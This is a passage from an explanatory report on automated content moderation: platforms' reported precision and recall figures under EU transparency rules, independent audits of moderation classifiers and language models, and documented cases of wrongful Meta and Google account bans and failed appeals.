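| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

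YouTube's figures for users' content show that its software is 98.92% accurate but catches almost no violations. These figures are consistent because nearly all the content follows the rules. Suppose the software checks 10 million items, of which about 108,000 break a rule. With 0.15% recall, it correctly removes about 162 of them. With 86.35% precision, it also wrongly removes about 26 harmless items. It misses nearly all the violations but correctly leaves up almost 9.9 million harmless items, so its accuracy is practically the same as if it had removed nothing.

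The recall figure may not describe YouTube's moderation as a whole. YouTube reported 30 million actions on users' content. If its software had taken all of them with this precision and recall, more than 17 billion items would have broken YouTube's rules in six months, or about 36 for each of the 479 million monthly users it counts in the EU. That is hard to believe. The recall figure may cover only removals made without a reviewer, since YouTube has traditionally sent most of what its software flags to human reviewers. It could also contain a misplaced decimal point.

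Facebook's reported accuracy of 100% has a similar explanation. If 5,000 posts in a million break a rule, then at 52% recall and 96% precision the software misses 2,400 of them and wrongly removes about 108 other posts. That is roughly 2,500 errors, so its accuracy is 99.75%, which rounds to 100%.

The same reasoning, run backwards, gives the last column of the table. Let s be the share of tested items that break a rule. For each violation in the test, the software misses 1 − recall. It also makes (1 − precision)/precision wrongful removals for every correct one. Adding the two kinds of error gives

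1 − accuracy = s × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision],

and the only unknown is s.

The results suggest that the companies tested their software on very different material. On Facebook and Instagram, at most 1% or 2% of the tested items were violations, as expected if the companies sampled ordinary posts. TikTok's figures fit only if about 96% of its test items broke a rule, so it probably tested items that had already been flagged. High precision is easy to reach on such material, because even software that removed every item would be right 96% of the time. TikTok's 97.6% is only slightly better, so it doesn't show that TikTok's software makes fewer mistakes than Facebook's.

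Snapchat's reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy can't all describe the same test. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, whatever the mix of items, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. Snapchat may have averaged results from several countries or systems. Other platforms may have done the same, which would make the shares implied by their figures less exact.

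Averages also hide differences between languages, which the rules require very large platforms to report. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country instead, and Pinterest gave only overall figures. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch and French posts, so it can't show whether a classifier performs badly in one of those languages.

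### From 96% precision to a number of mistakes

Facebook reported taking 171.81 million actions on its own initiative in the EU in the second half of 2025. If 96% precision held for all of them, about 6.9 million were wrongful, or about 37,000 a day. Rounding in the 96% figure alone means the total could be anywhere from 6.0 to 7.7 million.

The larger uncertainty is whether the 96% precision figure applies to all 171.81 million actions. The figure is supposed to describe automated systems, but reviewers made some of the decisions. More than three-quarters of the statements from Facebook and Instagram also concern accounts. If that share holds for Facebook's reported actions, no more than about 43 million concerned posts and other content, and 4% of those is 1.7 million. The remaining 5 million or so in the estimate would be people and businesses wrongly restricted or shut out. That part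 of the estimate depends on a precision figure that Meta may have measured only on posts, and a fake-account detector could be much more accurate than a hate speech classifier, or less accurate.

Meta advises against this kind of shortcut. Its *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company measures precision separately for smaller groups of removals, such as those under one rule, multiplies each group's error rate by its number of removals, and adds up the results. Worldwide, Facebook removes hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so its overall precision mostly reflects spam.

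Suppose software removes 100 million spam posts with 99% precision and 5 million violent posts with 60% precision. It makes 3 million mistakes, 2 million of them on violent posts, and its overall precision is about 97%. Applying the overall figure to all the removals gives the correct total, provided that it weights each group by its size, but applying it to the violent posts alone gives only about 140,000 mistakes. The 6.9 million could therefore be a fair total even though it would be useless for estimating mistakes under any single rule.

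### Meta's other precision figures

Meta had published a rough but much worse estimate a year earlier. When it announced in January 2025 that it would allow more speech, it said that one to two out of every ten of its removals may have been mistakes, which corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90%.

| Period | Scope | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of January 2025 | Meta's removals | 80–90% | 80–90% |
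| July–September 2025 | Worldwide | more than 90% | more than 87% |
| July–December 2025 | EU, automated systems | 96% | 97% |
| End of June 2026 | Worldwide | about 91% | about 92% |

Meta first published global precision figures for the third quarter of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) summarized them as about one wrongful removal in ten. That is at the better end of Meta's January estimate, and Instagram's figure is still within the January range. Meta's latest global precision figures are slightly higher.

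Meta has made a stronger claim about the United States. In a report from the second quarter of 2025, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, the company said that weekly enforcement mistakes there had fallen by more than 75%. Precision may have improved much less, because Meta had also deliberately reduced its enforcement. Suppose it once made 100 removals, 15 of them wrongful, and now makes 38, about four of them wrongful. Mistakes have fallen by roughly three-quarters, but precision has risen only from 85% to about 90%. Far fewer people lose a post by mistake, which is a real improvement, but about one removal in ten is still wrongful.

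The EU figures are harder to reconcile with the global ones. On Instagram, as many as 13% of removals worldwide were wrongful in the third quarter, compared with 3% of automated removals in the EU over a half-year that includes that quarter. The global figure also covers removals by human reviewers, who may make more mistakes than software, but they would have to be very poor reviewers to explain the gap. If software made 81% of Facebook's removals, as it did for ordinary posts in the EU, and was right 96% of the time, reviewers would have to be wrong in more than a third of their removals to bring the overall share of correct removals down to 90%. The EU and global figures probably also differ in the countries, rules or types of content they cover.

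Meta estimates precision from samples and calculates a range that should contain the true value in 95 of 100 such samples, according to its *Precision* (2025). The range accounts only for chance in the sampling, not for mistakes that labellers and reviewers share. Meta says the measurement covers "the majority" of enforcement actions, so it could miss a system that performs badly.

A six-month average can also hide a short failure. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. If the number had doubled for one week out of 26, users that week would have been about twice as likely as usual to lose a post by mistake. Precision for the half-year would have fallen only from 96% to 95.9%, which Meta would still have reported as 96%.

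### Different error rates in different languages

Before the template, Meta could choose its own indicator of accuracy. It chose an "automation overturn rate", the share of all automated removals that it later reversed. Overturn rates are usually calculated as a share of appeals instead. For Facebook and Instagram together, Meta's rate was 4.1% in the first half of 2025.

For ordinary Facebook posts in the EU's 24 official languages, every single rate was higher than that.

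| Language | Automated removals later reversed |
|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| English | 10.7% |
| French | 15.7% |
| German | 18.5% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Maltese | 24.7% |

The 4.1% includes closed accounts, advertisements and other items, which are numerous enough to outweigh the posts. The language figures may also leave out much of the spam, which often has no identifiable language. Complaints led Facebook to restore only about 3% of all the ordinary posts it had removed. Rates of 10% or 20% are hard to reconcile with that unless the language table covers a much smaller set of posts or Meta reversed many removals on its own initiative.

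Meta calls the measure "directionally approximate", but the Italian figure is high enough to be informative. If nine in ten of those reversals corrected real mistakes, at least 21% of the automated removals were wrongful, so precision for Italian posts was at most 79%. Facebook's 96% for the following half-year would then reflect either a large improvement or, more plausibly, a different mix of items.

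A low rate is harder to interpret, because Slovenian speakers may have complained less often than Italian speakers. Neither Slovenian's low rate nor Maltese's high one is enough to show whether software works worst in languages with little training data, as researchers often worry.

### What researchers can't check

Outsiders can compare the companies' numbers with each other but not with the posts, because a statement of reasons doesn't link to the content it concerns and usually describes the violation too generally to reconstruct the case. Papaevangelou and Votta cite a proposal by the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen that statements should include a web address or other identifier where possible. With a random sample of identifiers and access to the removed material, independent reviewers could estimate precision. The database records the paddling-pool photograph only as a removal under a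 rule about nudity or child protection, whether or not the removal was a mistake.

The database also lacks the language of most posts, because the law doesn't require platforms to record it. It doesn't include every removal either, because platforms don't have to file statements for removals ordered by a court or public authority. The Act gives approved researchers a separate right to request data from very large platforms. This data could fill some of the gaps, but Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantial obstacles to using that right.

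One assessment scored each platform's periodic report from 1 to 5 for format, consistency and completeness. X's report received 4.67, the joint highest score, but its entries in the database received 1, the lowest possible. The high score means that X filled in the template well. Neither the template nor the database can be used to verify the 99.8% precision that X reported for its software.

The figures also come without a declared target, which a test such as the reversal bound needs. Facebook could report 96% precision for one half-year and 90% for the next without breaking any commitment.

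## Experiments on classifiers and automated enforcement

The accuracy figures that platforms report don't show which harmless posts their software removes. Researchers outside the platforms can study this by running a classifier on posts that people have already labelled and examining its mistakes.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective. A website without its own classifier can send each comment to such a service and get back scores for categories such as insult or hate speech. In 2024 the researchers sent the services more than five million queries, all in English. The posts came from four public collections, each roughly half hateful and half harmless: Civil Comments (longer online comments), HateXplain (short posts with explicit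 language), the Social Bias Inference Corpus, or SBIC (real posts that often express stereotypes indirectly), and ToxiGen (partly machine-written sentences).

The table gives each service's false-positive rate, here the share of harmless posts that it flagged as hateful.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
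| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

The rates depend heavily on the dataset. Amazon's was about 7% on two of them and 44% on HateXplain. Perspective's rate of 3.3% on Civil Comments may be lower than it would be on unfamiliar comments, because Jigsaw published that dataset and could have trained Perspective on similar material.

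A low false positive rate can also mean that a service flags very little. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen sentences, but it missed 75% of the hateful ones. Still, given one hateful and one harmless sentence, it scored the hateful one higher 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more hate, but also produced more false positives.

A website that uses one of these services still chooses the threshold, the categories and what happens to a flagged comment. Jigsaw advises against full automation. Hartmann and colleagues used the highest relevant category score for each post, so a website that checks only one category might get fewer false alarms. Meta and other large platforms also run their own classifiers. The audit is therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes text classifiers make than of how many mistakes any platform makes.

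### Words that raise the score

On ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were labeled hateful, so the service flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

Most differences between groups are less clear. On the Civil Comments dataset, the services from Amazon, OpenAI and Jigsaw were worst at telling hateful from harmless comments when the comments were about LGBTQIA+ people. On the HateXplain dataset, Amazon's and OpenAI's services did better on that group than on any other. A service can seem biased against a group simply because a dataset includes more borderline posts about that group.

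Researchers compared the scores for about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the word for a group. In their example, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 and "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on every service, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24. Words for Latin American people mostly scored lower than "white" did.

With a removal threshold of 0.95, a calm sentence whose score rises from 0.30 to 0.54 stays up. An angry but harmless sentence may already score close to the threshold, so a small increase can get it removed.

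The training data are a likely cause. Of the HateXplain sentences used for this test, 85% of those containing a neutral word for a minority were labeled hateful, and the share was 97% for words about Muslims. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the word itself as evidence of hate.

Some harmless posts closely resemble hate. *Counter-speech* answers hateful remarks and often repeats them, and members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it about themselves. Two of the researchers read and categorized a sample of 928 false positives. Depending on the service, counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of the sampled false positives, reclaimed language up to 10%, descriptive statements 9% to 35%, and neutral mentions of a group 6% to 27%.

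These percentages are shares of the mistakes, not error rates. If counter-speech makes up 8% of a service's mistakes but only 2% of its harmless posts, the service flags it four times as often as the average harmless post. If it makes up 8% of both, the service flags it at the average rate. The researchers read only the mistakes, so they could not calculate how often the services flag counter-speech.

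### A full day of Twitter

Test sets in which half the posts are hateful make a classifier's precision look much higher than it would be on a platform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic sample, drawn from all public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of these tweets in eight languages under Twitter's hate speech policy. On average across the languages, only 0.29% were hateful.

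On Civil Comments, Amazon's service caught 92% of the hateful comments and flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones, so about 92% of its flags were right. If it had the same two rates on tweets, only about 3% of its flags would be right, because a much smaller share of tweets is hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.1, and the most popular open classifiers for each language. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, which was given no labelled examples, caught much of the hate but with very low precision. A platform that supplied examples or used a newer model might do better.

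The most common false positives were insults and swearing that targeted no protected group. Such posts made up 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets. The classifiers also flagged people who quoted hate speech to discuss it, much as the commercial services flagged counter-speech.

The classifiers still ranked tweets well. The top-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of all the hateful ones. If a platform deleted that 3.2%, roughly one deletion in 22 would be correct, but a reviewer who started with those tweets would find hate about 16 times as often as in a random sample.

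Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms should use software to choose what reviewers see and let people decide. They estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, even with three reviewers per tweet. The estimate optimistically treats the reviewers' decisions as correct, but it still weakens the argument that people post too much for reviewers to judge.

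### Languages with little training data

The classifiers did particularly badly in non-European languages. They didn't do well in English either, and their results were better in several other European languages. The study probably understates the problem for the smallest languages, because it included only languages that already had at least one academic hate speech collection.

Posts that require cultural knowledge are also difficult to moderate automatically. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) reports a test of language models from three companies on 171 Korean posts, selected because judging them required knowledge of Korean culture or internet slang. The models were right about 72% of the time on average. All three gave the same answer on 78% of the posts, but were right on only 72% of those.

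Agreement between the models therefore gave no evidence that they were right. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 40% of the posts and been right about 94% of the time when they did. The sample is small and was chosen to be hard, and the models are now old. But the result is a warning for any platform that sends uncertain posts from one model to another instead of to a person, as Meta seems to be doing.

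Local data can help automated moderation. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a small classifier they built for Singapore, which covers English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. They report that it beat several commercial and open systems across 17 benchmarks, though they were testing their own product. Another option is to give a language model relevant local documents along with each post. *Mod-Guide* (2026) notes that there is little research on whether this improves decisions about minorities, especially outside English and in the Global South.

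Language models can also overreact to surface features in English. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes models that did well when a test combined several criteria into one safe-or-unsafe label. When the researchers tested each criterion separately, most of the errors on one of them were false positives. A model can therefore score well overall while applying one criterion badly.

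### People and models on the same posts

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared people with seven language models. The models judged 3,306 English posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels, by Bluesky's definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats. Two of the researchers also labelled posts. The team treated Bluesky's own labels as human decisions because over 80% came at least a day after the post, a delay that makes human review plausible but doesn't prove it.

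On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators about as often as the human judges agreed with each other. The models agreed with the moderators on 84% to 91% of posts, and pairs of human judges agreed on 83% to 92%.

The researchers calculated false-positive rates only on posts where Bluesky and both researchers agreed. In those cases, the models wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of posts as rude and at most 2% as intolerant or threatening. (The paper's abstract reverses the pattern, stating that the models were better at clearing acceptable posts than at catching rude ones.) These were the easy cases, and a model would probably make more mistakes on posts the human judges disagreed about.

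These low rates are compatible with GPT-5.1's poor precision on Twitter, where hate was so rare that even a 2% false-positive rate would make most flags wrong.

The threat test results for three of the models partly measure Microsoft's filter. The researchers ran these models through Microsoft's cloud service, which blocked 255 to 324 of the test's posts before the model could answer, and they counted each block as a "yes".

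A comparison of this kind, with the posts and labelling method open to inspection, would be needed to confirm Meta's claim that its new models make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff. The Bluesky study can't confirm that claim because it used different models, rules and moderators.

### Who decides the correct answer

Every error rate in these tests depends on how accurately people labelled the posts. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts that all break a rule, but the labellers miss one violation in five. The test will count 200 of the removals as wrongful and show a precision of 80%, when the true figure is 100%.

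Researchers usually measure how far labellers agree with a statistic called *kappa*. It compares the agreement they reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when violations are rare. Tonneau and colleagues' labellers agreed on over 97% of tweets when they looked for scams, but their average kappa across languages was only 0.25. Nearly all tweets are obviously not scams, so labellers who disagreed about every suspicious one would still agree almost all the time.

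Labellers' agreement on whether tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral had a kappa of 0.50, which researchers usually describe as moderate. Kappa ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. The majority of three labellers decided each case, and the study's first author then checked every tweet that at least one of them had called hateful. This check makes the labels more consistent but gives a lot of weight to one person's reading of the policy.

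The commercial audit had a similar problem, even though Hartmann and colleagues tried to use only posts on which at least three labellers had agreed. When they read the sample of false positives, they judged 2% to 13% of them to be hateful, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. Some of the audit's false-positive rates are therefore probably too high, but the correction is far too small to make Google's results good.

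*The Gray Area* (2026) tests models on Reddit comments and treats disputed and undisputed moderation decisions separately. Readers can therefore distinguish a model's errors on clear cases from its decisions on cases where moderators themselves disagree. Leaving out disputed posts would make an error rate easier to defend, but it would also remove the cases people are most likely to argue about.

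All these tests used text, so they can't show how often software misreads a family photograph.

### Just above and just below the threshold

An earlier study, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), used Facebook's real removals to measure how they affect people's later behaviour. It analysed 412 million public comments by American adults from the summer of 2022. Cheng worked at Meta.

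Facebook scored each comment for violence and incitement. It hid comments above one threshold from the default view, and above a higher threshold it deleted them and warned the users who posted them. Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold should be very similar, so if the users who posted them then behave differently, deletion is the likely reason. This method, called a *regression discontinuity design*, comes close to an experiment without leaving violent comments online at random.

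Facebook also deleted some comments below the threshold after user reports and left up some above it, so the researchers had to adjust for this. Suppose Facebook deletes 10% of comments just below the threshold and 60% just above it, and users just above it have 0.05 fewer later comments hidden or deleted on average. The threshold changed whether the comment was deleted for only half of these users, so a deletion reduces the number of later comments hidden or deleted by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, on average.

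The table shows the main results, with 95% confidence intervals. Short threads had at most 20 comments before the one under study.

| Measured afterwards | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Short threads: new comments | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| Short threads: comments hidden or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| Users with no recent violation, 7 days: posts and comments | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
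| Users with no recent violation, 7 days: comments hidden or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |

Deletion roughly halved the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted from the same user in the following week. Much of this drop occurred because users posted less. Their activity fell by about 35%, which would account for about two-thirds of the drop if they had kept breaking the rules at the same rate per comment.

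After 28 days, users still had fewer comments hidden or deleted (a reduction of 0.19), while the effect on posting was no longer statistically significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion discouraged rule-breaking without discouraging people from commenting. The claim about commenting is less well supported, because the estimate for posting over 28 days ranges from 10 fewer comments to 6 more, which doesn't rule out a lasting loss as large as the one in the first week.

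In short threads, other participants also had fewer comments hidden or deleted, perhaps because they never saw the comment that would have provoked them. The study found no clear effect in longer threads, or when comments were hidden rather than deleted. Because most comments just below the deletion threshold were hidden, the study compares deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deletion relative to doing nothing.

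Tonneau, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later examined how often such deterrence had a chance to work. Five months after the day they studied, only about 20% of that day's hateful tweets were gone, and users had deleted some of those themselves. Meta has changed its system since 2022, raising its thresholds and introducing language models. A model that answers only yes or no, as GPT-5.1 did in the Twitter test, gives no scores, so there are none near a threshold to compare.

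The Facebook study can't show how wrongful deletions affect people, because the researchers didn't know which deleted comments had broken the rule. If a fifth of the deletions were wrongful, an average reduction of 0.12 could mean that every deletion led to that reduction, or that deserved deletions led to a reduction of 0.15 and wrongful ones led to none.

The outcome measure has the same weakness. It counts comments that Facebook hid or deleted, whether or not they broke a rule. If Facebook deletes a user's harmless joke and she stops joking, she will have fewer comments removed, which will count as better adherence to the rules. To distinguish better adherence from a drop in harmless comments, people would have to label a sample of the comments on both sides of the threshold. That sample would also show how many deletions just above the threshold were wrongful, though comments with much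 higher scores could have a very different error rate.

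## Wrongful account bans in case reports and testimony

In early June 2025, Instagram users in many countries began reporting that Meta had closed their accounts without warning. TechCentral.ie's *Instagram users complain of massive bans* (2025) reported that Meta often ignored their appeals, and that some users were accused of sharing child abuse material. Under Meta's rules, one violation of that kind is enough to close an account. Almost everything the public knows about these bans comes from the people who lost their accounts and the reporters they contacted.

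### From spring 2025 to autumn 2026

Meta closed a Dutch shop owner's account in April 2025 and a former London teacher's in May. After groups about parenting, birdwatching and gaming received violation notices, Meta admitted in June to a technical error affecting some Facebook Groups, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports. Meta denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram.

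In July the BBC reported, in an article reposted by RTC 89 FM, that more than 100 people had contacted it about wrongful bans. By August more than 500 had done so, according to BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*. South Korea's communications regulator asked Meta for a written explanation, and Meta's Korean office apologized for the "frustration".

The complaints continued into 2026. Families in Maryland told a local station in March that Meta had accused their daughters of child exploitation, and the New York Times reported several more cases in July. A petition against the bans grew from about 27,000 signatures in July 2025 to more than 65,000 a year later.

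The seven cases in the table come from BBC News, Arise News, SmarterArticles, CBS News (*Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*), The Next Web and CTV News.

| Account holder | Meta's accusation | Result of appeal | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| David, Aberdeen | Breach of child protection rules | Refused | Within hours of a press enquiry, with an apology |
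| "Lucia", Texas | Child sexual exploitation | Not reported | About seven hours after a press enquiry, without explanation |
| Madison Archer, Australia | Child sexual exploitation | Refused | After a press enquiry, with an apology |
| Sarah Jane Solomon, Maryland | Child sexual exploitation | Not reported | After a press enquiry, with an apology |
| Athenia Rodney, United States | Child exploitation material | Not reported | After the New York Times intervened |
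| Duncan Edmonstone, Cheshire | Breach of cybersecurity rules | Not reported | After 12 days |
| Talon Doak, Calgary | Child sexual exploitation | No answer after about 130 days | None by then |

Five of the seven got their accounts back after a journalist contacted Meta. This figure can't be used as an overturn rate, because reporters choose people whose stories seem credible and are unlikely to publish a case if the company shows them the ban was deserved. A company may also restore an account to avoid bad publicity, even if the ban was correct. Meta did admit a mistake to David, Archer and the Solomons.

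These cases are better evidence about how appeals work than about how many errors occur. Meta refused David's appeal, then reversed its decision within hours of hearing from journalists, who presumably knew little about his account that Meta didn't. Meta could have found the mistake earlier if someone had reviewed the case properly.

### Two bans from start to finish

In May 2025, Meta banned a former London teacher, whom BBC News calls Ryan, from Instagram for allegedly breaking its rule on child sexual exploitation. He spent a month appealing. BBC News understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and concluded that he had broken the rule. Meta restored the account at the end of July and told him by email that he had done nothing wrong.

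The BBC then asked Meta's press office about his experience. Hours later, Meta banned him from Instagram again and, for the first time, from Facebook. He regained his Facebook account after two days but was still locked out of Instagram when the BBC published its report. He told the BBC that he felt isolated and was afraid the police would knock on his door.

Nobody outside Meta knows what triggered Ryan's ban, so outsiders can't judge whether he broke the rule. But Meta confirmed the ban in June and apologized for it in July, and it can't have been right both times. If the apology was correct, a human reviewer upheld a wrongful ban. Human review of an appeal therefore doesn't guarantee a correct result, particularly if the reviewer sees the same limited information as the software.

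Jasmine Ault of Toronto apparently never reached a person. On 24 September 2026 she found that Meta had closed her 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts, one of them for her dog. SmarterArticles, relaying interviews by The Canadian Press and CBC News, reports that she stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of submitting her appeal, she learned that Meta had closed the case and would not allow another appeal. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules".

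Ault then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription she believed would give her access to human support. She got another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had "reached her limit of support interactions". When The Canadian Press asked Meta about her case, the company pointed to a blog post about its support services, including the launch of an AI assistant.

Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her. She found a record of suspicious logins from shortly before the ban, and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India. Meta hasn't confirmed this or given another reason, so it isn't clear whether her ban was wrongful. But her appeal ended before she knew what she was accused of.

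Other users describe even faster refusals. A California user named Urbina, accused of child sexual exploitation, said in ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* that Meta rejected her appeal in less than a minute. A reviewer could glance at one photograph in that time, but could hardly read an explanation and check years of posts. Refusals this quick are good evidence of automation, but a slow refusal doesn't show that a person reviewed the case carefully, since the appeal may have sat in a queue.

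### What people lose

Meta often closes several accounts together. Natalie Martinez, a mother near Chicago, told ABC7 Chicago that Meta first disabled an Instagram account promoting her son's soccer team (*Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*). It then disabled her Facebook page and several linked Instagram accounts, and she lost contact with a support group for her daughter's diabetes. If the first decision was a mistake, the links between accounts spread it to the others, much as one wrong entry in a matching bank spreads a mistake to other copies of the same picture.

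Relatives can lose their accounts too. In August 2026, Foran reported in *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn’t know why* that a mother who tried to get her daughter back on Instagram was locked out as well. Bans can also extend to WhatsApp, which many people in Europe use for work and childcare. According to The Next Web, the technology writer M.G. Siegler, whom Meta has banned three times, lost access to WhatsApp without warning or explanation.

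The financial loss depends on how much someone relies on one platform. Yassmine Boussihmed had spent five years building an Instagram profile for her dress shop in Eindhoven, and lost clients and more than 5,000 followers. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta accused them of fraud and deception without saying which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck, citing the New York Times. Meta took a week to reject their appeal. The artist behind the Vulva Gallery, a collection of educational drawings used by Britain's National Health Service, lost nine years of work on Instagram and her main source of income, according to The Fuller Project.

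Wrongful bans can cause personal as well as financial losses. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access for 12 days to private Facebook groups where patients exchange advice about treatment. He told BBC News that the groups were his "lifeline". When he got his account back, he regained the old messages but had missed the chance to read or give advice during that time.

A false accusation of child exploitation harms the user in addition to the loss of the account, and it may have consequences beyond the ban. Meta tells users that the law requires it to report suspected cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. A journalist who received this notice wrote in the Spokesman-Recorder's *When Meta Deletes You* (2026) that he didn't know which post had caused it. He wondered whether software had misread a discussion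 of Jeffrey Epstein or a hacker had posted something from his account.

A user can't tell from the notice whether Meta has filed a report about him, or from getting his account back whether Meta has withdrawn one. Mistaken reports also take up investigators' time. An abuse investigator testified at a trial in New Mexico that Meta's use of AI was flooding investigators with false claims, according to published accounts cited by CBS News.

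### Google and the medical photographs

Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in August 2022 that Google had closed a father's account in 2021 over photographs he had taken for a doctor. The father, a San Francisco man whom she called Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied them to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Two days later Google disabled his account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and the phone number he had through Google's mobile service.

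The San Francisco police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore the account and later defended its decision to the Times.

Mark's picture, like the mother's paddling-pool photograph, was new, so only prediction could have flagged it. But the ban also involved human review. Google said its reviewers had looked at the photographs and seen no rash or redness that would suggest a medical purpose. They did not have the nurse's request, which would have explained why the photographs were taken. The case is much better documented than the Meta bans because the police examined the material and reached a conclusion independently of Mark and Google.

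In late 2025, YouTube creators complained that channels had been wrongly closed. The owner of Enderman, a technology channel, said YouTube had closed it because of a supposed link to another channel, which he said had nothing to do with him. YouTube denied that automation was to blame for the disputed enforcement. If the link was false, YouTube misidentified who owned the channels, and a better video classifier would not have prevented the mistake. Viewers could not settle the dispute because they could not see the data behind the link.

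### Interviews and surveys

Researchers have interviewed banned users at more length than reporters usually can. In a comment submitted to the Oversight Board in January 2026, an unnamed writer summarizes several such studies by Carolina Are, calling them "my research". One is a 2023 paper by Are and Pam Briggs on marginalized creators, such as sex workers and people who post about sexuality. Participants who had been banned by mistake reported losing thousands in earnings, and several felt hopeless or depressed.

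Their appeals often ran into problems before anyone could have judged the case. For some, the appeal button didn't work or led to a blank page. Others sent identity documents, which Meta rejected as invalid. This particularly affected transgender users and sex workers, whose documents might show a different name or gender from their account.

Participants who recovered their accounts said they did so through journalists or people who knew someone at Meta. Some participants without such contacts turned to hackers, who claimed to work at Meta and asked for around $2,000. The participants could not verify that claim, so someone Meta had wrongly banned might also lose money to a scammer.

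The comment also describes malicious reporting, in which a group of people repeatedly report an account to try to get it closed. A user who is suddenly banned without explanation can't tell whether malicious reports or a classifier error caused the ban, though the two would need quite different remedies.

Interviews of this kind can't show how common these experiences are, because the researchers looked for people who had lost accounts. A survey that also includes people who have had nothing removed can at least compare groups. Oliver Haimson and colleagues published one in 2021 and found that conservative, transgender and Black participants reported more removals of posts and accounts than other participants. The conservatives' removals often involved material that broke the platforms' rules. Transgender and Black participants often said the posts they lost were about their identity or racism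 and had followed the rules or fallen into a grey area.

The difference matters because a higher removal rate for a group does not by itself prove error. But the survey relied on participants' descriptions of their own posts, and it dates from before the ban wave and Meta's new models. Newer figures tend to be counts of complaints. According to LatAm Journalism Review, CTRL+Z, a nonprofit that campaigns against technology companies over consumer harm, has counted 154 complaints from news outlets and journalists about suspended or blocked accounts since 2025, including 57 in 2026. The count is preliminary, and the group has not established how many of the suspensions were wrongful.

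### Hacked accounts and guessed causes

After hackers took control of Athenia Rodney's accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material, according to The Next Web. Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success.

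If the hackers posted abuse material, the software may have classified it correctly, and the mistake was to hold Rodney responsible. More accurate classifiers wouldn't prevent that mistake, and might lead to more such bans by catching more of what hackers post. Meta would need to check whether an account had been taken over before closing it permanently. Such takeovers are not rare. The Next Web also reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

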